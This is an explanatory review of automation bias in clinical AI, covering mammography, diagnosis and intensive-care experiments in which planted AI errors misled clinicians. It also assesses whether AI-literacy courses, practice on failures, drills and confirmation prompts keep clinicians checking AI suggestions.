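# Keeping clinicians questioning AI suggestions: training, periodic drills and confirmation prompts

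## Why do clinicians stop questioning an AI system that is usually right?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of conditions such as sepsis, propose diagnoses and draft notes. In most of these uses, the system offers an AI suggestion, such as a diagnosis, finding, order, risk score or draft text, and a clinician accepts, changes or rejects it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, describes the clinician's new role as an AI reviewer, the final filter for the model's output, but adds that people do not always review effectively or consistently.

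These systems often help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. But a clinician who has seen a system give the right answer several hundred times in a row tends to stop checking it, and so misses the error when it comes.

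### The basic terms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A doctor shows this bias by dropping a plan to order blood cultures after reading a low sepsis score, without looking at the patient again. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system indicates that a case is normal (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*).

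Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable. Challen and colleagues give the example of a busy clinician who stops considering alternatives once a usually predictable system has produced the diagnosis the clinician already had in mind. They add that people catch the fewest errors when they are doing several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift. Complacency overlaps a good deal with automation bias, which concerns what a person does with the system's output rather than how closely they watch the system.

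One of the two kinds of mistake that result is the commission error, which means following a wrong AI suggestion. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had mislabelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

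Clinicians make an omission error when they miss a problem because the AI did not flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 experiment on these errors, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten mammography readers reviewed the cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 where the tool had missed a cancer. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. The readers were still examining the images, as eye-tracking cameras showed that their fixations fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

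The same readers did better with the tool on healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. A false mark gives the reader a spot to inspect and dismiss, while a missed cancer has no mark to draw the reader's attention. The sample was small and the researchers had filled it with AI errors, but the difference matters for designing safeguards because a check that starts from what the AI has flagged cannot catch what the AI has missed.

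Over-reliance means following AI advice on a problem a clinician would have solved better alone, as Chen's readers did with cancers they had found six weeks earlier. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is better than the clinician's own judgement. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

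A trial that Sánchez reviews may show under-reliance. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they may also have asked the model poor questions, and the trial did not measure which. Either way, a method that makes clinicians more sceptical can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

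### How checking falls away

Each correct suggestion gives clinicians a reason to check the next one less closely. Up to a point this is sensible, since nobody re-measures every result from a laboratory analyser. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents that write code, found the familiar pattern that people check less when the system performs well. It also found that they check more after a failure, though the effect appeared short-lived. One participant failed a task that had seemed to go well, suspected a trap and checked the second round more thoroughly. The participants were not clinicians and some of the evidence is self-reported, but the finding suggests that a single bad experience with an AI system will not keep a doctor alert for long.

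Once clinicians trust a system, they turn their attention to other work. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. On this account, clinicians can become complacent without being lazy, because other tasks on the ward usually seem to need their attention more than the AI's output does.

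Automation bias can also occur without a heavy workload, though. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs for nine simulated patients, with correct computer advice, incorrect advice or none. Compared with no advice, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3% in simple scenarios, by 24.5% in simple scenarios with interruptions and by 26.7% in complex ones. The students accepted false alerts 65.8% of the time in the simple scenarios and somewhat less often in the others. Neither interruptions nor complexity increased the effect of incorrect advice. A simulated session poorly represents the end of a long shift, but the students followed incorrect advice even in simple scenarios without interruptions.

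Checking also takes effort every time but is useful only when the AI is wrong. The effort depends on the kind of suggestion. A clinician can verify a box drawn around a suspected polyp at a glance, but Sánchez points out that verifying a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to the system more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

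Suppose a clinician receives 50 AI suggestions a day, spends 30 seconds checking each one, and catches every error. The checks take 25 minutes a day, and if the system is usually right, most of them will find nothing wrong.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Errors the clinician meets | Checking time for each error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 a day | under 2 minutes |
| 2% | 1 a day | 25 minutes |
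| 0.1% | 1 in 20 working days | 8 hours 20 minutes |

At a 2% error rate, the clinician gets a daily reminder that the system is fallible. At 0.1%, finding each mistake takes more than a full working day of checking, and if errors fall at random, more than a third of 20-day stretches will contain none. The remaining errors may still be serious, but the clinician no longer has a daily reminder of them, and reminders become rarer as the system improves.

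Errors may also be harder to see when they are rare, even for someone who is looking for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Something similar happens in breast screening. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared a laboratory test set, in which half the cases were cancers, with real screening work, in which 1% were, and found that clinicians missed cancers in real screening that they detected in the test set.

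The effect is not universal. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. These experiments also concern rare diseases, so extending the effect to rare AI errors is an inference. It is reasonable because a reviewer checking AI output for mistakes is also searching for an uncommon target, often without knowing what it looks like.

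### Two experiments in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of automation bias with medical AI. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for every image. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

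When the AI suggested the correct category for a mammogram, readers at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 19.8% of the mammograms, moderately experienced readers for 24.8% and very experienced readers for 45.5%. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that leads to needless follow-up.

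These figures come from an experiment that used planted suggestions rather than a real AI, and the readings had no consequences for any patient. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the researchers acknowledged another limitation, which is that they did not compare these results with reading without AI. The drop from 80% to 20% therefore combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones, and unaided readers might have scored somewhere in between.

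Studies with a baseline find less harm. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but 60 points is a poor estimate of the harm one wrong suggestion does in ordinary practice.

Unlike the earlier experiment, a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan included readings without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the design. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with AI suggestions, and then with AI suggestions plus heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing the parts of the image that most influenced the model. The researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions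 by one category to create plausible errors, without telling the radiologists.

Radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180) when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it after deciding, they abandoned a correct first answer for the wrong suggestion in 33.9% (61 of 180). The second result is perhaps stronger evidence that the suggestion swayed them, because a radiologist may choose a neighbouring category without any prompting, but in these cases they had already given the right answer. Deciding first, which many people propose as a safeguard, evidently did not protect these radiologists much on its own.

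With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. Familiarity may explain part of the gain, because the heatmap session came last, when every reader had already seen the same images twice. In the study of 457 clinicians, image-based explanations gave no significant protection. The Milan paper reports other limits: one hospital, six readers, a test set in which half the cases were malignant, and far more AI errors than a deployed system would make. It presents its results as evidence of the direction of the bias and whether it can change, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening.

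Experience gave some protection in Milan, where the most experienced readers followed the wrong suggestion in 30.0% of AI-first cases and the least experienced in 41.7%. The comparison is weak because each group had only two radiologists. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found full protection among very experienced readers. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when reading alone but only 23.3% with the AI, while very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Experience seems to help most when the expert can quickly see that the AI is wrong, and it would be unwise to rely on it in other situations.

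Both mammography experiments used an error rate of about 30%, the top row of the table above. Readers still followed many of the wrong suggestions, even though they met one every few cases. Neither experiment could measure what happens when only one suggestion in a thousand is wrong, and a study of that error rate would need a very large number of cases to collect enough errors.

### A pessimistic conclusion, and the methods proposed in spite of it

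In a 2010 research review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". They found that automation bias also affects both groups, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If they are right, much of what hospitals might try first will fail. But their review predates all the AI systems described here, and training that cannot prevent a bias might still reduce it, for example by helping clinicians catch one more error in five.

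Several methods aim to keep clinicians checking AI suggestions. Teaching covers how AI systems fail and how automation bias works. In practice on AI failures, clinicians work through cases in which the AI suggestion is wrong, so that they meet such errors before a patient is at stake. A reliance drill plants deliberate errors in a working system's output to test whether users catch them. Unaided practice is regular clinical work with the AI switched off, meant to prevent deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse. A fall in unaided detection at four Polish colonoscopy centres may be an early sign of deskilling. With a confirmation prompt, the clinician has to confirm, re-enter or justify an action before it goes through. These prompts can add to alert fatigue, the decline in attention that occurs when alerts are too many or too often useless.

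## Does teaching clinicians about AI errors make them catch more of them?

Nobody has shown that it does. Hospitals and medical schools have run AI courses for several years, and clinicians usually feel better prepared afterward, but very few studies have then tested whether they notice wrong AI suggestions. The main trial that did so found that trained physicians still did markedly worse when the AI was wrong. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 claim that training cannot prevent automation bias, but does not confirm it, because the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

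### What the courses teach

Courses in AI literacy, the ability to use AI tools and judge their output, typically cover how models work, how they fail and how to verify an answer. *Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a 30-minute workshop for doctors training in internal medicine at the Mayo Clinic. The instructor explains that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces probable text and is not a source of evidence. Such models may cite papers that do not exist, repeat outdated guidelines or give a wrong recommendation in a confident tone. The workshop also covers the model's biases, such as a tendency to agree with the user, and the doctor's, including automation bias.

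Each resident then asks a chatbot about a fictional patient and compares the answer with those of one or two colleagues. The answers often differ, and the instructors want residents to see this before they learn the method for checking, which has three steps:

1. Rephrase the question, ask the model to justify its answer and say how uncertain it is, and see whether the answer holds.
2. Compare the claims with guidelines, the research literature or the sources the model cites.
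3. Decide whether the recommendation suits this patient's circumstances and wishes.

The first step is quick, but it only catches answers that change when the question is reworded. A model that has learned an outdated dose may repeat it every time. The second step would catch that error, but it requires looking things up, which clinicians stop doing once a system is usually right. The workshop addresses this by matching the amount of checking to the risk, so a draft patient leaflet gets an ordinary edit, while a proposed diagnosis is treated as a hypothesis until the doctor has verified it.

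Of 72 eligible residents, 53 answered a survey before the workshop and 44 answered one after it. The share who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60% to 80%, and the share worried about inaccurate predictions rose from 70% to 89%. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not track how individuals changed, and they did not test whether residents could find an error. It is therefore unclear whether the rise in confidence is a benefit. Residents may have become better at checking AI output, but if they only became more confident, they may check it less.

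For *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers*, Woods, Lyons and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2024 and found 27 evaluated programmes with about 2,160 learners. Two-thirds of the programmes introduced AI in general terms. About half covered its limitations and risks, but only a third taught safe use or critical appraisal. Nearly half lasted less than a week.

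Twenty-one of the 27 studies measured attitudes, such as confidence or willingness to use AI, and six tested knowledge or skills. Two assessed whether behaviour at work changed, counting things like starting an AI research project. None measured any benefit to patients, and none randomly assigned people to take the course or not.

### The trial of trained physicians in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues went further and tested physicians on wrong AI suggestions. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

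Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, copied in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

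Physicians who received the planted errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the single diagnosis they thought most likely, they scored 76.1%, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

These averages understate how much an error affected the physicians who saw it. Only three of the six cases contained a planted error, so if the errors did no harm in the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The averages therefore include people who may never have seen a planted error. But if the group's most likely diagnoses were as good as the control group's on the sound cases, they still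 scored about 62% on the flawed ones, so many of the wrong recommendations evidently misled no one.

The size of the main gap also depends on the marking scheme. In the registry entry, the most accurate leading diagnosis earns 18 points, a reasonable one earns 9, and each supporting finding or alternative diagnosis earns 1. The reasoning score therefore largely measures whether the physician named the right disease, so the trial's two results overlap heavily. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), planned only 2 points for the best leading diagnosis. That weighting might have produced a different main gap, but it would not have changed the result for the leading diagnosis, because a reasonable answer earns half marks under both schemes.

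### What the trial cannot show

Because every participant took the course, the trial measures the harm that remains after training, not the effect of training. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points to the same errors, which would mean the course helped a great deal. They might also have lost 14, or fewer if the course made physicians trust the chatbot more. The paper's conclusion that errors harm performance "even in AI-trained physicians" is correct, but readers could easily take it to mean that the training failed, which the trial's design cannot show.

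The trial also had no group working without AI, but an earlier trial by the same researchers, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did. In that trial, 58 LLM-trained physicians worked through up to six cases. Those with access to the model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If physicians without AI in the later trial would have scored close to 42.6%, then even the group whose AI advice was wrong half the time did better than it would have without AI. This comparison is rough because the cases and marking may differ between the trials.

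In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source has a similar effect. If so, a mistaken note from a colleague would have lowered the scores about as much, and the result shows little about automation in particular. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors attributed to a person.

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam with no AI help, with correct AI explanations, or with authoritative but flawed ones. Correct explanations did not improve accuracy, while flawed ones lowered it below that of the students working alone. The misled students also tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong, so they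 had lost the doubt that might have led them to ask someone. The trial shows that wrong AI output can be worse than no advice, which Qazi's trial could not show. It does not show that a chatbot misleads people more than a textbook or a senior colleague would.

The objection is a good one about the cause of the errors. It matters less for patient safety, because a misdiagnosed patient is no better off if a human could have caused the same mistake. One AI system can also give the same wrong answer to every clinician who uses it, whereas a mistaken colleague usually misleads only a few. The objection matters most for deciding what to teach. If people absorb wrong information from any source, lessons on how language models work may be irrelevant, and a general habit of checking a diagnosis against the patient's findings would protect against errors from both AI and colleagues.

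### Studies that come close to a comparison

Several recent studies don't actually compare trained clinicians with untrained ones, although they appear to. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues tested 326 physicians from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course that told them to evaluate the AI's output and reasoning instead of simply accepting it. Average scores rose from 56.9% to 77.6%. But the physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test, and nobody took that test with the AI but without the course, so access to the model might explain the whole gain.

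The participants also came away believing AI was more accurate than they had thought, and they were more willing to use it. That is an improvement for someone who had been ignoring good advice, but it could make matters worse for someone already inclined to accept whatever the system suggests. Average test scores cannot separate these two effects.

Comparisons across trials are also hard to interpret. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that AI support may help more when it comes with literacy training. In the trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 barely raised scores that were already fairly high, whereas the trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 points after adjustment. But the Pakistani physicians without AI scored only 43%, leaving far more room for improvement, and the two trials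 used different models in different countries. LUMS describes training in evaluating AI output as essential for safe adoption, and its researchers' course covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong. That may be sensible advice, but the trial could not test it because everyone took the course.

In a pilot exercise reported in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on a diagnostic case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the AI had influenced them. Accuracy rose overall, most among students whose first answers were weakest. Despite the lecture, 26 students did worse after consulting the chatbot, while 65 improved and 94 did not change.

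Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did. They could evidently tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but not whether it had helped. This is a problem for any course that relies on telling people to watch for undue influence, because good and bad advice seem to feel alike to the person receiving them. The pilot had no group that skipped the lecture and none that reconsidered the case without AI, so a few of the 26 students might have abandoned a good answer even without the chatbot.

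A randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues tested warnings that AI could be wrong, rather than a course. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that these standard warnings made no meaningful difference to how medical students diagnosed cases after receiving feedback labelled as coming from ChatGPT. The students already gave that feedback less weight than people usually give to advice, and the researchers suggested that further caution has little effect when credibility is so low. The result may therefore not apply to clinicians who have come to trust a system over hundreds of correct suggestions.

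*Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025) was a survey without a training arm. Final-year students judged ten answers, five of them wrong, from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and said which parts of their earlier education had helped. They identified errors with 56% accuracy, barely better than guessing right or wrong on each answer. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* incorrectly cites this as the students' accuracy "even with such training". The low score is a reason to teach students about AI errors, but it doesn't measure what an AI course achieves.

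Longer experience under supervision might do more than a short course. Ong and colleagues also discuss a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of clinical rotations, during which they used AI tools supervised by experienced clinicians. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. All of these measures were self-reported, though, and keener students may have put more effort into everything, including the AI tools.

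No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to a course or no course and then counted the AI errors they caught. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's group has since tested a prompt meant to encourage scrutiny, but all 72 physicians also had AI training.

The missing trial would not be hard to design. Half the participants would take the course first, and then everyone would see the same mixture of right and wrong suggestions. The researchers would count both the errors each group caught and the correct suggestions it rejected, because a course that made doctors distrust every suggestion would also help them catch more errors. If training halved the 14-point loss that Qazi and colleagues measured, the two groups would differ by about 7 points. Detecting a 7-point difference takes roughly four times as many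 people as detecting a 14-point one, or about 176 physicians instead of 44.

Qunaibi and colleagues recruited nearly twice that number. They considered a control group impractical because the course was what motivated people to finish, but a waiting list would solve this by letting the control group take the course afterwards. One small study in the review by Woods and colleagues used a waiting list, with 33 people taking a two-day course while 29 waited. It measured satisfaction, confidence and knowledge rather than the AI errors people caught.

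## Does practising on AI failures work better than being told about them?

Practising on failures works better than a warning in the laboratory. Engineering students who experienced an automated aid's failures in training caught later failures that students who had only been warned tended to miss. But the practice mostly helped with the kind of failure they had trained on, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison with clinicians.

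### The Berlin experiments

Most of the evidence comes from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Manzey also co-wrote the pessimistic 2010 review. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within range by itself, but occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis with a list of repair steps.

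Students could check the aid against raw readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading appeared only when clicked and vanished after 10 seconds, so checking took effort. A log of the clicks recorded how much each student checked. Students also had to note down one value every minute and click on an icon that appeared at random, so they always had something else to attend to.

The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, the aid then worked perfectly for half of them but missed two of the ten faults for the other half. The second group recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit. Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes, with 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

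When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had received only the warning failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised on missed faults. The students who had practised had also been checking more while the aid was silent, at 19 clicks a minute against 14. At the next miss the difference was much smaller, with 22.2% of the warning-only group and 18.2% of the practice group failing to respond.

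Practising on missed faults did not visibly protect students against the false diagnosis. About 74% of students followed it, and the proportion was nearly the same in both groups. During the earlier faults, both groups had looked at only about 60% of the readings relevant to the diagnoses they received.

In an earlier Berlin experiment, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, some students saw the aid give false diagnoses during training. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had received only a warning, but they did no extra checking while the aid showed no alarm. The students apparently judged the reliability of the alarm and the diagnosis separately. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, since operators ought to know which parts of a system are reliable, but it means training has to include failures of every function.

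If the same holds in medicine, the practice cases have to contain the kinds of error that the clinician's own tool makes. Practising on a chatbot's wrong diagnoses may do little to help a mammography reader find cancers that the detection software has left unmarked, the kind of error that misled the readers in Chen's experiment.

The samples were small. The researchers excluded one student, and the percentages suggest that a few other records were missing, so 80% against 18.2% probably means eight of ten students against two of eleven. A rough 95% interval for that difference is 20 to 80 percentage points. Because the groups were so small, practice on missed faults may also have helped a little with false diagnoses without the experiment detecting it. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of encountering failures from the effect of the feedback that came with them.

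### One failure during the work itself

The warned students did better at the second miss, which suggests that people learn about as much from one failure on the job as from failures in training. The practised students missed the tenth and thirteenth faults equally often, which is evidence against the thirteenth simply being easier to notice.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested the idea more directly on 88 engineering students, this time with false diagnoses (*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 2012). All the students had heard that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check it (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*, a first report of the same experiment). For half of them, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong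 one.

Of the students who had not met an earlier AI failure, 20.4% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The table shows the number who did so in each group of 22.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Most of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by only one student. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasted or wore off.

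The students' checking is better evidence of a lasting effect. In the two-hour sessions, students who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference persisted to the end of the session, and the extra checking did not take significant time. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and slowly recovered as the aid kept being right, but they went on checking. A hospital that surveys its clinicians' trust in an AI system may therefore learn little about whether they still check it.

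Opening the right readings did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of the five could not recall them correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the false diagnosis, but it had been much lower than normal.

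In another experiment in the same paper, 18 students followed the first false diagnosis they saw, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. The students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. So an instructor who sees a trainee open a patient's chart can't assume the trainee has taken in what it says. Practice on AI failures should probably require trainees to state what the evidence shows before they accept or reject the suggestion.

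The Berlin results partly support the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Warnings alone left many students vulnerable to failures. Experiencing a failure worked better, but two of the 44 students who had experienced one still followed the system the next time it failed.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes and kept to the AI's labels

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it. The Berlin students could hardly miss a wrong repair, because the warning light stayed red. On a ward, a patient may recover after a wrong AI suggestion or deteriorate after a right one. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians learned little from such outcomes in two online experiments with 223 participants.

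Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the drug had the same effect in both groups. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

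In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 for patients labelled "high" and "low" alike. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of "high" patients and 56% of "low" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 69.5 and 51, respectively. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. Physicians still gave it to 78% of "high" patients and 37% of "low" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2.

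Because the physicians followed the labels, they saw less evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to tell how such patients did without the drug. About 13 of the 30 "low" patients went untreated, and for that group the average rating was almost exactly right. Lack of evidence is a weaker explanation in the second experiment, where the average physician left six or seven "high" patients and 19 "low" patients untreated. But most patients recovered anyway, and people tend to credit a treatment when they often see recovery follow it. Vinas and colleagues chose the high recovery rate for that reason.

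They also accept that the physicians may have been sensible to defer. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories or information on whether anyone had validated the AI system, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications. These are good reasons to trust the labels at first, but weaker ones for the ratings the physicians gave after 60 outcomes, especially for a drug that did nothing.

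Unlike the Berlin students, these physicians were not warned that the system could fail, and nobody went over the results with them. One patient's outcome could not show that the labels were wrong, because the pattern appeared only across many patients. Practice on AI failures therefore probably needs someone to point out where the AI went wrong. The two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but researchers could test it by showing half the physicians a running table of recovery rates for each label.

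### Simulated patients and a failing AI

The closest medical equivalent of the Berlin simulator is a study in intensive care. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation and then prescribed again. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made four safe and two unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

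The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. After one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse used a script to try to change the physician's mind, but this changed the dose only 5% of the time.

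The physicians did much better than the radiologists had in the mammography experiments, but their errors were easier to catch. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that physicians stopped. The physicians also knew that nobody had yet evaluated the system prospectively, in new patients. Eye-tracking, which worked for half of them, showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones but did not return more often to the chart or monitor to investigate. They may have recognised the doses as absurd on sight, in which case they could have missed a subtler error.

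At the end, the researchers told the physicians that the AI recommendations were artificial, so that the experience would not bias their views of real systems. The study shows how well physicians catch planted errors of this kind, but not whether catching them is good training, because the researchers did not measure whether the session changed how the physicians handled later AI suggestions.

Other educators have proposed simulations but have not yet reported results. *Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care* (Teng, Tsuei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "AI sign-out drill", in which a team reviews an AI-written patient summary for the next shift. The team traces the main claims to the source data, identifies what is missing, states what remains uncertain and decides what would make it stop and escalate the case. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and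 Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is intentionally wrong.

The medical students studied by Hayden and colleagues could not reliably tell helpful from harmful AI influence. The researchers suggest combining coursework with AI cases and a debriefing led by teaching staff, where the group reviews what happened and an instructor can show students which change of mind was a mistake. This suggestion fits the contrast between the Berlin students and Vinas's physicians, but the pilot did not test it.

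Trainers may not need to plant errors. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* describes simulated handovers from the operating room to intensive care, in which an AI system listened and wrote the notes. Five notes contained 18 errors, including seven wrong statements and five omissions. In one case, the system recorded ephedrine when the team had said phenylephrine, a different drug. Trainees used the transcripts and notes in debriefing to identify omissions and discuss the limits of AI. They found this valuable, but the evidence comes from interviews.

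Ordinary clinical training may also help clinicians resist wrong AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast imaging cases. Those who had completed a breast imaging rotation had about one-eleventh the odds of being misled by wrong AI output (odds ratio 0.09). With so few residents, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and those who had done the rotation may have differed in other ways. No trial has tested whether an hour of training on AI failures prevents more errors than an hour of breast imaging training.

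### The risk of teaching too much distrust

The aid in the first Berlin experiment failed on two of ten training faults. A clinical AI system may be wrong far less often, so a session with many failures could lead trainees to overestimate its error rate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing within expected bounds. Warnings can have a similar effect. *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education*, a systematic review, reports that explicit warnings about AI errors occasionally led students to undervalue valid suggestions.

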